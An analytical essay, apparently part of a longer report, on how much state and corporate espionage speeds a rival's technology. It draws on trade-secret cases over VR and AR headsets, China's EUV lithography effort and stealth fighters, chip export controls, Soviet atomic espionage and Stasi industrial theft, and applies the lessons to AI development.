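Source code is the text that programmers write, which a program called a compiler turns into instructions a computer can run. Someone who has only the compiled program can use it but will find it hard to change. With the source code, they can alter it, combine it with other software or put another company's name on it. A thief can make a perfect copy of source code in minutes, which is impossible with a lens.

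An exact copy is also easy to recognise. In 2021 an engineer left Valeo, a French company, for the chip designer Nvidia while the two firms were working together on a project for Mercedes-Benz. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data* (2025) reports that Valeo employees later spotted their own code, word for word, during a video conference. The companies settled in December 2025, a month before the scheduled trial.

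### The Meng case

The closest thing to a proven case of state espionage in virtual reality is about 20 years old and concerns training simulators. Quantum3D, of San Jose, California, made software that drew realistic moving scenes for military and commercial customers. Its Mantis program simulated real-world motion, and its viXsen program trained fighter pilots to use night-vision equipment such as thermal cameras.

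Xiaodong Sheldon Meng, a software engineer born in China, worked for Quantum3D from June 2000 to March 2003 and then as its consultant in Asia until the end of that year. By January 2004 he was a manager at Orad, a direct competitor. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Chinese National Charged with Stealing Military Application Trade Secrets*, prosecutors alleged that he gave a demonstration in Beijing in May 2004 to a subsidiary of a state-owned aircraft manufacturer. They also alleged that he met members of the Chinese air force in September, installed a demonstration unit at a Chinese navy site on 15 September, and on 21 October asked someone to take it back.

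The unit was Orad's graphics system. Meng had altered Mantis to look like Orad's own software and included it in the demonstration, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Chinese National Convicted of Economic Espionage* (2007). Prosecutors also accused him of using Quantum3D's products in proposals to the Thai and Malaysian air forces. Investigators found that he had taken source code for at least six products, along with more than 100 other items.

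The authorities first charged Meng in December 2004, and a later indictment contained 36 counts. In August 2007 he pleaded guilty to two of them, one for possessing the Mantis trade secret, intending and knowing that this would benefit the Chinese navy's research centre, and one for exporting the viXsen source code without a licence. In June 2008 a judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison, the most his plea agreement allowed, and fined him $10,000. It was the first sentence for economic espionage under the 1996 Economic Espionage Act, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced for Economic Espionage* (2008).

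After the guilty plea, an FBI official called the conviction a blow to people who use theft to avoid the "long and costly process of research and development". In this case Orad avoided that process by showing customers software it had not written. In its three press releases, the department mentions no sale to the Chinese navy and no Chinese simulator based on the stolen programs. It says that Meng exported viXsen to China, where he had been living, but does not name anyone there who received the code.

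The navy's engineers had five weeks to see what the software could do, and they might have copied the compiled program. That could have helped them decide what to buy or build, but would have taught them little about how to write better software. The closest evidence of research in the record is a June 2004 email in which Meng said he had "genius engineers" in China who were interested in developing sensor products. That email concerned the Malaysian proposal, and no product is known to have followed.

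Source code is also less useful to someone who cannot get it to run. Prosecutors listed three Quantum3D programs that Meng tried to compile in the summer of 2003, but did not say whether he succeeded. Large programs depend on particular compilers, other software and sometimes special hardware, so even a former employee may struggle to rebuild one outside the company.

Meng's guilty plea makes the link to a state firmer than in the case of Linwei Ding, whose espionage convictions the judge threw out. But the link is only that Meng, a salesman trying to win contracts, meant the navy to benefit. Nothing in the public record shows that the navy asked for the software or knew where it came from, and Meng disguised Mantis, which suggests that he did not want customers to know.

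### Later disputes over headsets

The best-known accusation of copying in augmented reality, which adds computer graphics to the wearer's view of the real world, came from the American company Magic Leap. Chi Xu worked there from July 2015 to August 2016, then founded Nreal in China in early 2017. In January 2019 Nreal showed its $499 glasses. Magic Leap called them "strikingly similar" to its own confidential designs, Engadget reported, and sued Xu and Nreal that June.

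Magic Leap had spent seven years and $2 billion on its headset, according to TechNode (2020), while Nreal had glasses to show after about two years. The two companies did different work, so the five-year difference cannot be treated as time saved by theft. GamesIndustry.biz's *Nreal files motion to dismiss Magic Leap copycat suit* reports that Nreal pointed to differences in weight, appearance, chips, cost and function. In February 2019, after talks with the chip company Qualcomm, Nreal showed a version that ran on an Android phone instead of a custom computer worn on the hip. A company that enters a market late can often buy parts that the first company had to develop.

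Judge Lucy Koh dismissed the suit in June 2020. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* says that Magic Leap had not identified any specific confidential information that Xu used. Magic Leap argued that it should not have to name secret projects in a public document, but Koh thought it could be more specific without revealing the details. She gave the company 30 days to amend its complaint, so her ruling did not settle whether Xu had taken anything.

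Magic Leap had run into the same problem in 2017, when a judge in its suit against a former executive, Adrian Kaehler, found that it had not described its alleged secrets with "reasonable particularity", according to the National Law Review's *Judge Orders Magic Leap to Be More Precise*. When engineers leave with knowledge but no files, it is hard to separate the company's secrets from general skill in the field.

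The evidence was better when Apple sued Di Liu, a Vision Pro engineer who left in 2024 for Snap, a maker of augmented-reality glasses. Apple accused him of copying thousands of files in his last days at the company, including design schematics, research records and supply-chain data (Smith, 2025, *Apple is suing a former senior employee, alleging he stole trade secrets*). Much of this information could not be obtained by taking a Vision Pro apart. At Snap, Liu led work on optics, cameras and sensors for seven months. 9to5Mac's *Apple settles lawsuit with ex-employee who stole Vision Pro trade secrets* reports that he settled by returning the files and paying damages, and that he apologised publicly. Apple did not accuse Snap of wrongdoing, and there is no public evidence that the files sped up Snap's work.

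A larger case concerns consumer devices that OpenAI plans to sell. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees. Apple alleges that they used stolen product designs, manufacturing methods and supplier information to develop the devices faster, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). Fortune (2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI encouraged job candidates still working at Apple to bring components and prototypes to "show-and-tell" sessions. OpenAI denies any interest in other companies' trade secrets.

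Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reports that the judge said in October he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, but the trial is not due until July 2027. Some of what Apple complains about is legal. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor quoted in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), said that California allows a company to hire hundreds of a competitor's staff, but that using documents they took would be a problem.

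These later disputes are all between companies, or between a company and a former employee. Nreal had Chinese investors, but that does not make its case an exception. Shunwei Capital, which led Nreal's 2019 funding round, was started by the founder of the phone maker Xiaomi, and Magic Leap itself had money from the Chinese company Alibaba. The known cases do not support the claim that stealing headset designs has sped up a national research programme.

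### A chip-making machine in Shenzhen

China is trying to build extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which Lohn thought would be difficult to build even from stolen designs. Its progress is better evidence of what a state can do with a rival's hardware. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines commercially. Each costs about $250 million and weighs up to 180 tonnes. Lasers hit molten tin 50,000 times a second to produce the light, which is focused by mirrors that take months to make.

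ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, but a secret government project in Shenzhen completed a prototype of one in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The report relies mainly on two unnamed people familiar with the project. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built the prototype by reverse-engineering the company's machines. They used parts salvaged from older ASML equipment and others bought second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer.

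About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while a camera above each desk records how they do it. Anyone who succeeds gets a bonus. This work rebuilds knowledge that the parts alone do not supply, but the project also needed experienced people. Reuters' sources thought that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

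By December 2025 the prototype was producing extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. It was many times larger than ASML's machines. Its weakest part was the optics, because the researchers had struggled to get mirrors as good as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

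ASML had its first working prototype in 2001 and took another 18 years to reach commercially available chips. If the Shenzhen team makes a working chip in 2030, it will have taken five years from its own prototype. This comparison overstates China's speed, since one working chip is a much lower bar than commercial production. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that in October 2026 experts still doubted that China could develop a viable machine within ten years. According to Tom's Hardware, a light source that the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex had just unveiled produced only 15 watts, far less than commercial production requires.

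China has done better with the older generation of machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began producing its own advanced version in 2026. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean specialist quoted by Jo, had still not heard of an earlier Chinese machine of this generation being used in mass production. Both can be true, because a new machine has to run reliably for a long time before a factory can depend on it.

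Nobody can say how much of this progress came from espionage. Hiring retired engineers and buying old equipment can be lawful, and the project team also benefited from knowing that the technology works. Theft may have contributed. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing its secrets. According to court documents, the engineer went on working in Beijing with government support. But Reuters does not connect that case with the prototype.

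A headset is far simpler than an EUV machine, so a rival that stole a prototype should need much less time to rebuild the knowledge missing from it. But a competent rival would also need less time to develop its own headset.

### Whether headset technology would speed up AI research

There appears to be no public evidence that virtual-reality technology, stolen or not, speeds up AI research. In the products now reaching the market, AI supports the virtual-reality technology instead. XREAL, formerly Nreal, announced glasses for autumn 2026 that use Google's Gemini models and a Qualcomm chip, according to its *A New Era of XR Begins*. A rival that stole the design would learn how to show an AI model's answers to the wearer, but not how to train the model.

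Headset sensors and simulators might help develop some kinds of AI, for example by recording hand movements that engineers could use to train robots. No known theft has helped in this way, and a headset's lenses, displays and tracking software would not help a laboratory that is short of chips or training methods.

Chip technology has a much clearer connection to AI. The files stolen from Google concerned how to use chips efficiently, while a working EUV machine would let China make more advanced chips. According to Reuters' sources, export restrictions have held back advanced chip production at Huawei, the Chinese company that coordinates much of the lithography project. But even if the project meets the government's target, its machine will not make a working chip before 2028, and Chinese AI developers would wait longer for chips in useful numbers.

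## What a receiver needs to use stolen technology

The graduates in Shenzhen who take lithography machines apart and rebuild them are acquiring absorptive capacity, the ability to use outside knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm's ability to do this depends largely on what it already knows about the subject. Firms gain much of that knowledge as a by-product of their own research, so research both produces inventions and helps a firm use other people's.

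Part of their evidence came from studies of how people learn. In one, students who already knew Pascal learned LISP, another programming language, much more effectively than students with no programming experience. In another, students wrote new programs by imitating examples, and their success depended on how well they understood why the examples worked. Engineers with stolen source code are in much the same position. They can run the code without understanding it, but they will struggle to adapt it if they don't know why it works.

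A single expert is not enough to make use of stolen technology. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", employees who follow outside developments and explain them to their colleagues, but note that the colleagues also need substantial background knowledge. When a field is changing fast and nobody knows where a piece of information will be useful, it is best for a firm to show it to many people. This is risky for a state that steals secrets, because the theft is more likely to leak as more engineers see the stolen file.

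Cohen and Levinthal also warned that a firm that doesn't invest in a field early may never catch up. They were writing about companies and lawful learning, but the same reasoning suggests that a country that replaces research with theft will gradually lose the ability to use what it steals.

A moderately capable receiver may gain more from stolen technology than either a beginner or a strong competitor. In an invented example, a beginner would need ten years to develop a technology and cannot understand the stolen files, so the theft saves it no time. A more capable receiver would need two years on its own and nine months with the files, a saving of 15 months. A laboratory close behind the leader would need five months on its own and two with the files, a saving of three months.

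### Why advanced weapons became harder to copy

Andrea and Mauro Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) used absorptive capacity to explain why China had not matched America's best weapons despite years of spying. It argued that imitation is cheaper and faster than invention only if the imitator can acquire the necessary skills and equipment fairly easily and the inventor's knowledge spreads. Both conditions held for industrial countries around 1900, but they have become much harder to meet as weapons have grown more complex.

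A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each component can interfere with others, and the number of possible pairs grows from about 125,000 with 500 components to 45 billion with 300,000. Most pairs never interfere, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Aircraft software has grown too, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015.

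Small errors can ruin the result. Three screw heads that protrude less than an eighth of an inch are enough to make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Asked in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019) whether fears of Chinese cyber-espionage were overblown, Mauro Gilli replied that having foreign designs is much better than not having them. But stolen designs may be out of date, omit how the parts fit together, or contain instructions that make no sense to an outsider.

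Factories have also become more specialised. Early in the twentieth century, carmakers could switch to making aircraft engines with much the same machines and skills, but by the Cold War this was no longer possible. A spy ring run by John Walker of the US Navy helped the Soviet Union learn how to make America's quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. The Soviet Union later bought suitable machines illegally from a Japanese company, so a receiver can sometimes obtain a missing resource separately.

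Much of the remaining knowledge is tacit and spread across thousands of people. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a defector could supply only a fraction of what a rival would need. Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. The United States spent ten years and more than $90 million relearning how to make Fogbank, a material for nuclear warheads that it had produced in the 1980s. Few records had survived, and almost all the experts had left.

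### The Dreadnought and the stealth fighter

The Gillis tested their argument on two rising powers, one of them Germany. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with the firepower of two or three earlier ones. Germany had been building modern warships for little more than a decade. Its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed research on the turbines that made the Dreadnought fast, and the navy had ignored intelligence about the new design since 1903.

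Germany still matched the Dreadnought within three to five years. By 1910–11 German companies were making turbines as good as Britain's, and in some cases better. Krupp, the leading German steelmaker, produced six-inch armour that protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British armour. When the two fleets met at Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells hit their targets, compared with 2.3 per cent of German shells.

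China had much more help in trying to match the F-22, a stealth fighter that entered US service in 2005. Between 2007 and 2011, Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117, an older American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, hired foreign engineers, and bought foreign engines to study.

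China began work on its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s and commissioned it in 2017, about 20 years later. The F-22 had taken just as long. The J-20 was easier to detect from the side and rear, and its engines could not sustain supersonic flight efficiently. China spent about $22 billion on military engines between 2010 and 2015, but the engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015.

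The Gillis calculated that imitation had made each J-20 only 14 to 20 per cent cheaper than an F-22. The prices they cite, $100–120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22, give a saving of 16 to 30 per cent. In any case, the price of one aircraft is a poor measure of how much theft saved in research.

The comparison shows that a great deal of stolen information did not quickly produce an equal aircraft, but the theft may still have saved time. When China began, it could build only fighters based on Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s, and it might have needed 30 years without foreign help. Germany already had some of the world's best steel and chemical companies. Some of the difference between the two cases may therefore come from how far behind each country started rather than from the growth in complexity.

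### The critics and the later aircraft

In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth*, Robert Farley, an expert on military technology, questioned whether the two cases were comparable. He argued that the Dreadnought mostly recombined existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. Japan and the United States had thought of a battleship with only big guns before Britain did but built theirs more slowly. Farley thought precision-guided weapons were a better modern comparison, and China had mastered those more successfully than stealth.

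The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that several of the Dreadnought's components were themselves new, and that it was the most complex weapon of its day. They added that the F-22 also built on earlier work. The F-117 had looked as large as a golf ball on radar and the F-22 as large as a marble, which they considered an improvement, not a revolution. This is a fair defence of the comparison, but it does not answer Farley's more important objection. Many weapons that matter, such as cruise and ballistic missiles, are within reach of a wide range of industrial countries, so the argument applies only to the most complex systems.

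Farley also pointed out that the article neglected export controls and the lawful arms trade, and that China was second only to the United States in stealth. In a second article in The Diplomat, the Gillis replied that being second may be of little use when a small defect lets the enemy see an aircraft first. They found the slow spread of stealth remarkable because a Soviet physicist had published the underlying theory in 1962.

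Before the Gillis' article appeared, the political scientist Michael Horowitz had taken nearly the opposite view, writing that specific technologies were not difficult to copy and that closer links with civilian industry could make military technology increasingly "lootable". *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) continued the debate in the journal that had published the article, and included a reply from the Gillis. The disagreement is about whether civilian industry can supply the skills that a complex weapon requires. The Gillis thought it mostly could not, because stealth and similar technologies have few civilian uses.

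China's later aircraft weaken the Gillis' forecast more than their theory. By 2021 China was flying J-20s with its own engines. It displayed a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, in November 2024, and a month later people filmed two new tailless military aircraft over Chinese cities. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China’s military capabilities*, an opinion article, argues that China has caught up with the West or even overtaken it. It quotes a Pakistani officer on the air battle of May 2025, in which Pakistan said its Chinese-made J-10C fighters had shot down several Indian aircraft. The J-10C is not a stealth fighter and relied on long-range missiles, so its success is better evidence for Farley's point about missiles than for or against the argument about stealth.

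The Gillis wrote that China might catch up, but not in a fraction of the time or at a fraction of the cost. Two decades of spending and testing are consistent with that, but they weaken the case for reading the article as a promise of lasting American superiority.

### Whether the argument applies to AI

AI is closer to the technology of 1906 than to the F-22 in two respects. First, a stolen AI model is a finished product, whereas a stolen fighter design still has to be built, which is difficult. The model's weights can be copied repeatedly without loss, and there are no manufacturing tolerances to meet. Second, the equipment is less specialised. A stealth fighter needs tools and tests that hardly any other industry uses, but the same Nvidia chips can run almost any company's model.

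China's aircraft makers were also decades behind when they began the J-20, whereas its best AI laboratories were four to six months behind in summer 2026. These laboratories also have researchers who know how leading American companies work. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis notes that Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and was an intern at Google Brain and Meta. DeepSeek reportedly recruited most of its research team in China. Both companies have the absorptive capacity to use almost anything spies could bring them.

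The Gillis' argument applies better to the system that trains a model than to the model itself. Developers used two chips for an important training run in 2012 and were building clusters of hundreds of thousands by 2025, according to RAND. To match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C. If each chip fails on average once in 50,000 hours, a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure every half-hour, and a cluster of 300,000 has a failure every ten minutes. Engineers must keep the training run going through these failures, and much of the skill this requires comes from experience.

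Stolen training code may also depend on the victim's hardware. Nvidia supplies software that coordinates large clusters, and no Chinese alternative matched it in 2025. A laboratory that stole code written for Nvidia's chips would have to rewrite and retest much of it to run it on Huawei's. In 2019 the Gillis expected AI to assist human intuition, not replace it. That still seemed largely true of rewriting code for different chips in autumn 2026, when OpenAI's agents failed most of the hardest coding tasks for software that runs finished models.

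The political scientists Emily Goldman and Richard Andres have argued that software spreads faster than older military technology because it requires little capital or industrial capacity. Their argument holds for copying a frontier model but not for training one. Leading Chinese laboratories can largely overcome shortages of data and skilled engineers, and the main resource they lack is compute.

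### China's shortage of compute

In 2025 RAND estimated that the United States had six to ten times as much AI compute as China. China makes too few advanced chips to close the gap. American officials thought Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, and in August 2026 Rostoum wrote that its output was still a fraction of what American factories could make. She expected compute to decide the race, but thought export controls would give American companies only a few extra years.

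China has obtained many chips by evading those controls. According to RAND, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about three million dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, for a Chinese company secretly acting for Huawei. RAND considered them equivalent to about a million Nvidia H100s, although the technology was about four years behind the best. Smuggling had usually involved tens of thousands of chips. Deceiving TSMC may have helped Chinese AI more than any known theft of files.

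In July 2026 the White House's Michael Kratsios suggested that Moonshot had evaded export controls to obtain Nvidia chips. TechCentral.ie reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating Moonshot and other Chinese companies. But according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, since January 2026 the department has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, subject to a limit on volume and a 25 per cent tariff.

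Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world (*Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig). But a data centre in Malaysia with no Chinese owner could buy the chips and let a Chinese laboratory use them over the internet.

The Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned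 buyers. The department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule aimed to bring remote access into line with existing limits on shipments.

Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its compute and prefers foreign suppliers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute, which could delay its next model, Kimi K4, until mid-2027. The new rule could also delay Z.AI's overdue GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later, one person familiar with the matter told Reuters in a report carried by The Business Times.

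A doubling would matter a great deal if it lasted. Suppose Moonshot's best model equals American models that are five months old, and each new release improves on the last by as much as before but takes twice as long. A year later, its best model would equal American models that are 11 months old. The effect could be smaller, because Moonshot might improve its models more with each release. The forecast also comes from unnamed sources and assumes a complete loss of access, whereas the rule requires licences and does not forbid all rentals. As of early December 2026, it was too soon to measure the result.

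### How a shortage changes the value of stolen methods

A shortage of chips makes a stolen method more valuable to a laboratory because the theft saves the compute needed to find it, but less useful because the laboratory still needs compute to train a model with it. For example, a laboratory might need 60 units of compute for experiments to find a new method, then 30 units to train a model with it. If it steals the method and can trust it without further tests, it needs only the 30 units for training.

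| Compute available each month | Time without the theft | Time with the theft | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 units | 6 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 7.5 units | 12 months | 4 months | 8 months |

Halving the laboratory's compute doubles the time the theft saves, because each experiment the laboratory avoids would have taken twice as long. But it also doubles the time the laboratory needs to use the method. A leading laboratory with 150 units of compute a month could do all the work, including the experiments, in about 18 days, and then start looking for the next method.

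The benefit is also mixed when measured in effective compute. A method that doubles efficiency is equivalent to 10,000 extra chips for a laboratory that has 10,000, and to 100,000 extra chips for one that has 100,000. The smaller laboratory gains less, although it may need the gain more. If it cannot assemble enough chips to finish a training run before the resulting model would be out of date, the method is of little use to it.

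Export controls may make espionage more attractive while limiting what it can achieve, because stolen files don't provide the computing power the receiver needs for its next training run.

RAND's comparison with factories helps to explain why China has nonetheless produced strong models. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product by devoting every line to it, but it cannot make many products at once or sell them in large numbers. Likewise, China can concentrate its chips on a few important models, but the shortage limits how many laboratories can compete, how many approaches they can try and how widely they can offer the results. Theft may therefore help a single project much more than the country's AI industry as a whole.

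### What China would want to steal

The value of stolen technology also depends on the receiver's goals. If Lohn is right that China cares more about spreading cheap, good-enough models than about building the most capable one, a six-month lag matters less to it than American officials assume, because most customers do not need the newest model.

The behaviour of Chinese companies partly supports him. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that American developers keep their leading models closed and charge for access, while many Chinese developers let anyone download and modify theirs. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls Chinese open models "unavoidable" in global competition. Releasing the weights also suits a country short of chips, since foreign users run the models on their own hardware.

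A state with this aim would have less use for a stolen frontier model. No Chinese company could safely publish one, because the owner could compare the weights with its own and would probably recognise them even after some further training. Methods that make models cheaper to run, let a small model do the work of a large one, or get more out of each chip would be more useful. The files Ding took from Google concerned the last of these. Such methods can spread quickly through open releases. CNAS (2026) points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed gains from an American model, others can distil those gains from that developer's model.

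Kimi K3 is evidence against drawing the contrast too sharply. An expert on Chinese AI quoted in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) saw the model as an ambitious attempt to escape Chinese models' reputation as a cheap alternative. Companies and their government can also have different goals. An intelligence agency would care little how many people use a model. Stealing a single copy could be worth the effort if it was better than any Chinese model at finding software flaws, even if only the agency ever ran it.

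## What past state espionage gained

No confirmed theft from an AI developer has left enough evidence to show how much time the thief saved. Historians and economists know far more about two older campaigns, the Soviet Union's theft of atomic bomb secrets and East Germany's theft of Western industrial technology.

### What Soviet spies delivered

Soviet intelligence learned in September 1941 that Britain and the United States were discussing an atomic bomb. That was almost a year before the Americans set up the Manhattan Project to build one, according to the US Department of Energy's history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*. In October a Soviet agent in London passed on a British report that 25 pounds of enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb.

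In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian says that Moscow did nothing with the report. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Stalin's secret police, suspected a trap because the information seemed too good. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942 and made it a crash programme only in August 1945, after the Americans bombed Hiroshima.

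The historians John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev estimate that Soviet spies delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project. It covered methods of separating uranium, plans for a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and data on plutonium. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, independently supplied the design of the plutonium bomb.

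The plutonium design was valuable because the Soviet Union had little good uranium ore, and making plutonium from poor ore was cheaper and quicker than enriching uranium. But plutonium does not work in the simplest kind of bomb, in which a gun fires one piece of nuclear material into another. The chain reaction starts too soon and blows the pieces apart. The Americans instead used implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides.

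*Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011) argues that the most valuable thing Fuchs and Hall revealed was that the gun design had failed. Knowing this saved Soviet physicists from pursuing a design that would not work, and a stolen record of failed experiments could help an AI laboratory in the same way.

### How the Soviet Union checked the material

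Only Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, saw all the intelligence. They feared some of it was false, so they had separate teams work on the same problems without knowing about each other. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he suggested promising lines of research at meetings and seminars, and the physicists worked out the results themselves.

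Two spies had supplied the plutonium design, which made a hoax less likely. The project's leaders still had good reason to be careful, since they expected Stalin to have them shot if the first test failed. The test succeeded on 29 August 1949, with a bomb almost identical to the one the Americans had tested in July 1945.

### How much time the Soviet Union saved

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built an atomic bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from spies, which implies that spying saved 16 to 40 months. The Department of Energy's history gives a saving of at least 12 to 18 months.

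In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), the historian Michael Gordin doubted that spying had saved any time, because Soviet scientists spent so long checking and adapting what they received. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks the time saved is hard to quantify. In the comments on his blog post *Why spy?* (2015), he points out that the Soviets redid all the work themselves, and that most of the work of building a bomb is making the nuclear material.

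The size of the Soviet project supports Wellerstein's point. Holloway cites official figures showing that more than 600,000 people worked on it in 1951. About half of them were mining uranium or looking for it. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get the uranium. Soviet scientists sent to Germany that May had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a town there, and Kurchatov estimated that this find alone brought the first experimental reactor forward by a year.

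A stolen design saves no time if the project is waiting for something else. Suppose physicists need three years to design a bomb, engineers need four years to make the plutonium, and both groups start together. If spies cut the design work to one year, the bomb is still ready after four. The spies can bring that date forward only by helping the engineers make plutonium faster.

Soviet spies supplied some information about reactors and plutonium, and checking a finished design is usually less work than inventing one. It is therefore more plausible that espionage saved the Soviet atomic project a year or two than that it saved no time. But Holloway's dates are a historian's judgement, which nobody can test by repeating the project without the spies.

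Some of the saving came from public information. The bombing of Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb was possible. Days after bombing Nagasaki, the American government published the Smyth Report, a book-length account of the Manhattan Project. It left out many details but showed how large a successful programme had to be and which methods were worth trying. Soviet engineers used it as a guide and filled some of the gaps with stolen documents.

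### Why certainty is a gain

Gordin accepted that espionage "surely saved much uncertainty" even if it saved no time. If a government's scientists were equally likely to finish a bomb in four, six or eight years, a stolen design that guaranteed a bomb in six years would leave the average wait unchanged but remove the one-in-three chance of waiting eight. The government could also order factories for the stolen design before its own physicists had proved that it works, with less risk of wasting the money.

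Certainty can also change foreign policy. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev argue that Stalin supported North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, after refusing in 1948, partly because he thought his new bomb would deter the Americans from intervening. Gordin found that Stalin did not consider nuclear weapons very important in themselves, which is some reason for caution about this argument.

An AI laboratory could benefit in a similar way. If it has enough chips for only one large training run, a stolen recipe may let it commit them all to a method it would otherwise have considered too risky.

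Stolen research can also create false confidence. Fuchs passed on early American ideas for the hydrogen bomb. In May 1952 Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, wrote that the Americans had since found these ideas wrong on every important point. He thought a Soviet programme based on them would have failed in the same way. Edward Teller, the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, disagreed and warned that the Soviet Union might be well ahead. Bethe's argument applies to any theft from an unfinished project, because the thief copies the leader's mistakes along with its discoveries.

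### Comparing the bomb with AI

China's AI laboratories resemble the Soviet bomb project in two ways. They have strong researchers, as the Soviet Union did. In 1941, before seeing any stolen documents, the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium. China also lacks advanced chips, just as the Soviet Union lacked uranium, and documents cannot replace either resource.

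The comparison fails for model weights, because a stolen model is already a finished product. Engineers can also test its abilities within days, whereas Soviet scientists had to produce enough plutonium for a bomb before they could test the stolen design.

The benefits of stealing a bomb design also last longer than those of stealing an AI model. The Soviet bomb could still deter an attack after the Americans had built better ones, while a stolen model loses its advantage as soon as the thief's own models catch up. Holloway's dates imply that espionage saved the Soviets at least 16 months, more than twice the four to six months by which Chinese models trailed released American ones in summer 2026.

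How much a rival gains from stolen ideas depends on what drives progress in AI. Some researchers hold the scaling hypothesis, the view that today's methods will produce far more capable systems if developers train larger models with more compute. If they are right, China's laboratories already know the main idea, and stealing more ideas will do little to make up for a shortage of chips. Stolen ideas will help much more if progress depends on insights that are hard to find but easy to describe, like the discovery that a plutonium bomb needs implosion.

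AI progress seems to depend on both, as Kaplan's account of Anthropic's recent models suggests. Training very large models also takes a lot of practical engineering, so a spy could steal something useful even if the scaling hypothesis were true.

### East Germany's industrial spies

The Soviet bomb is a single case, so historians have to guess what would have happened without the spies. East Germany stole information for many industries over two decades, which lets economists compare industries that received a lot of it with those that received little.

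Western countries restricted sales of advanced technology to the communist bloc, and the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, stole much of what the country's industry could not buy. State companies could send requests to the Stasi. In November 1986, for example, Wolfgang Biermann of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked for samples of a one-megabit memory chip and documents about it, and agents delivered several items in 1988.

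The Stasi's database of everything its informants sent survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. The economists Glitz and Meyersson (2017) used it in their working paper *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*. The database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information, nearly all from 1970 to 1989. Half of the 2,968 informants supplied four items or fewer, while one who worked at the East German embassy in Washington supplied 5,344.

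Stasi staff described each item with keywords such as "microelectronics" or "metallurgy". Glitz and Meyersson matched the most common keywords to 16 industrial sectors and placed 151,627 items in at least one sector. About two-thirds of these items concerned computers, electronics and office equipment.

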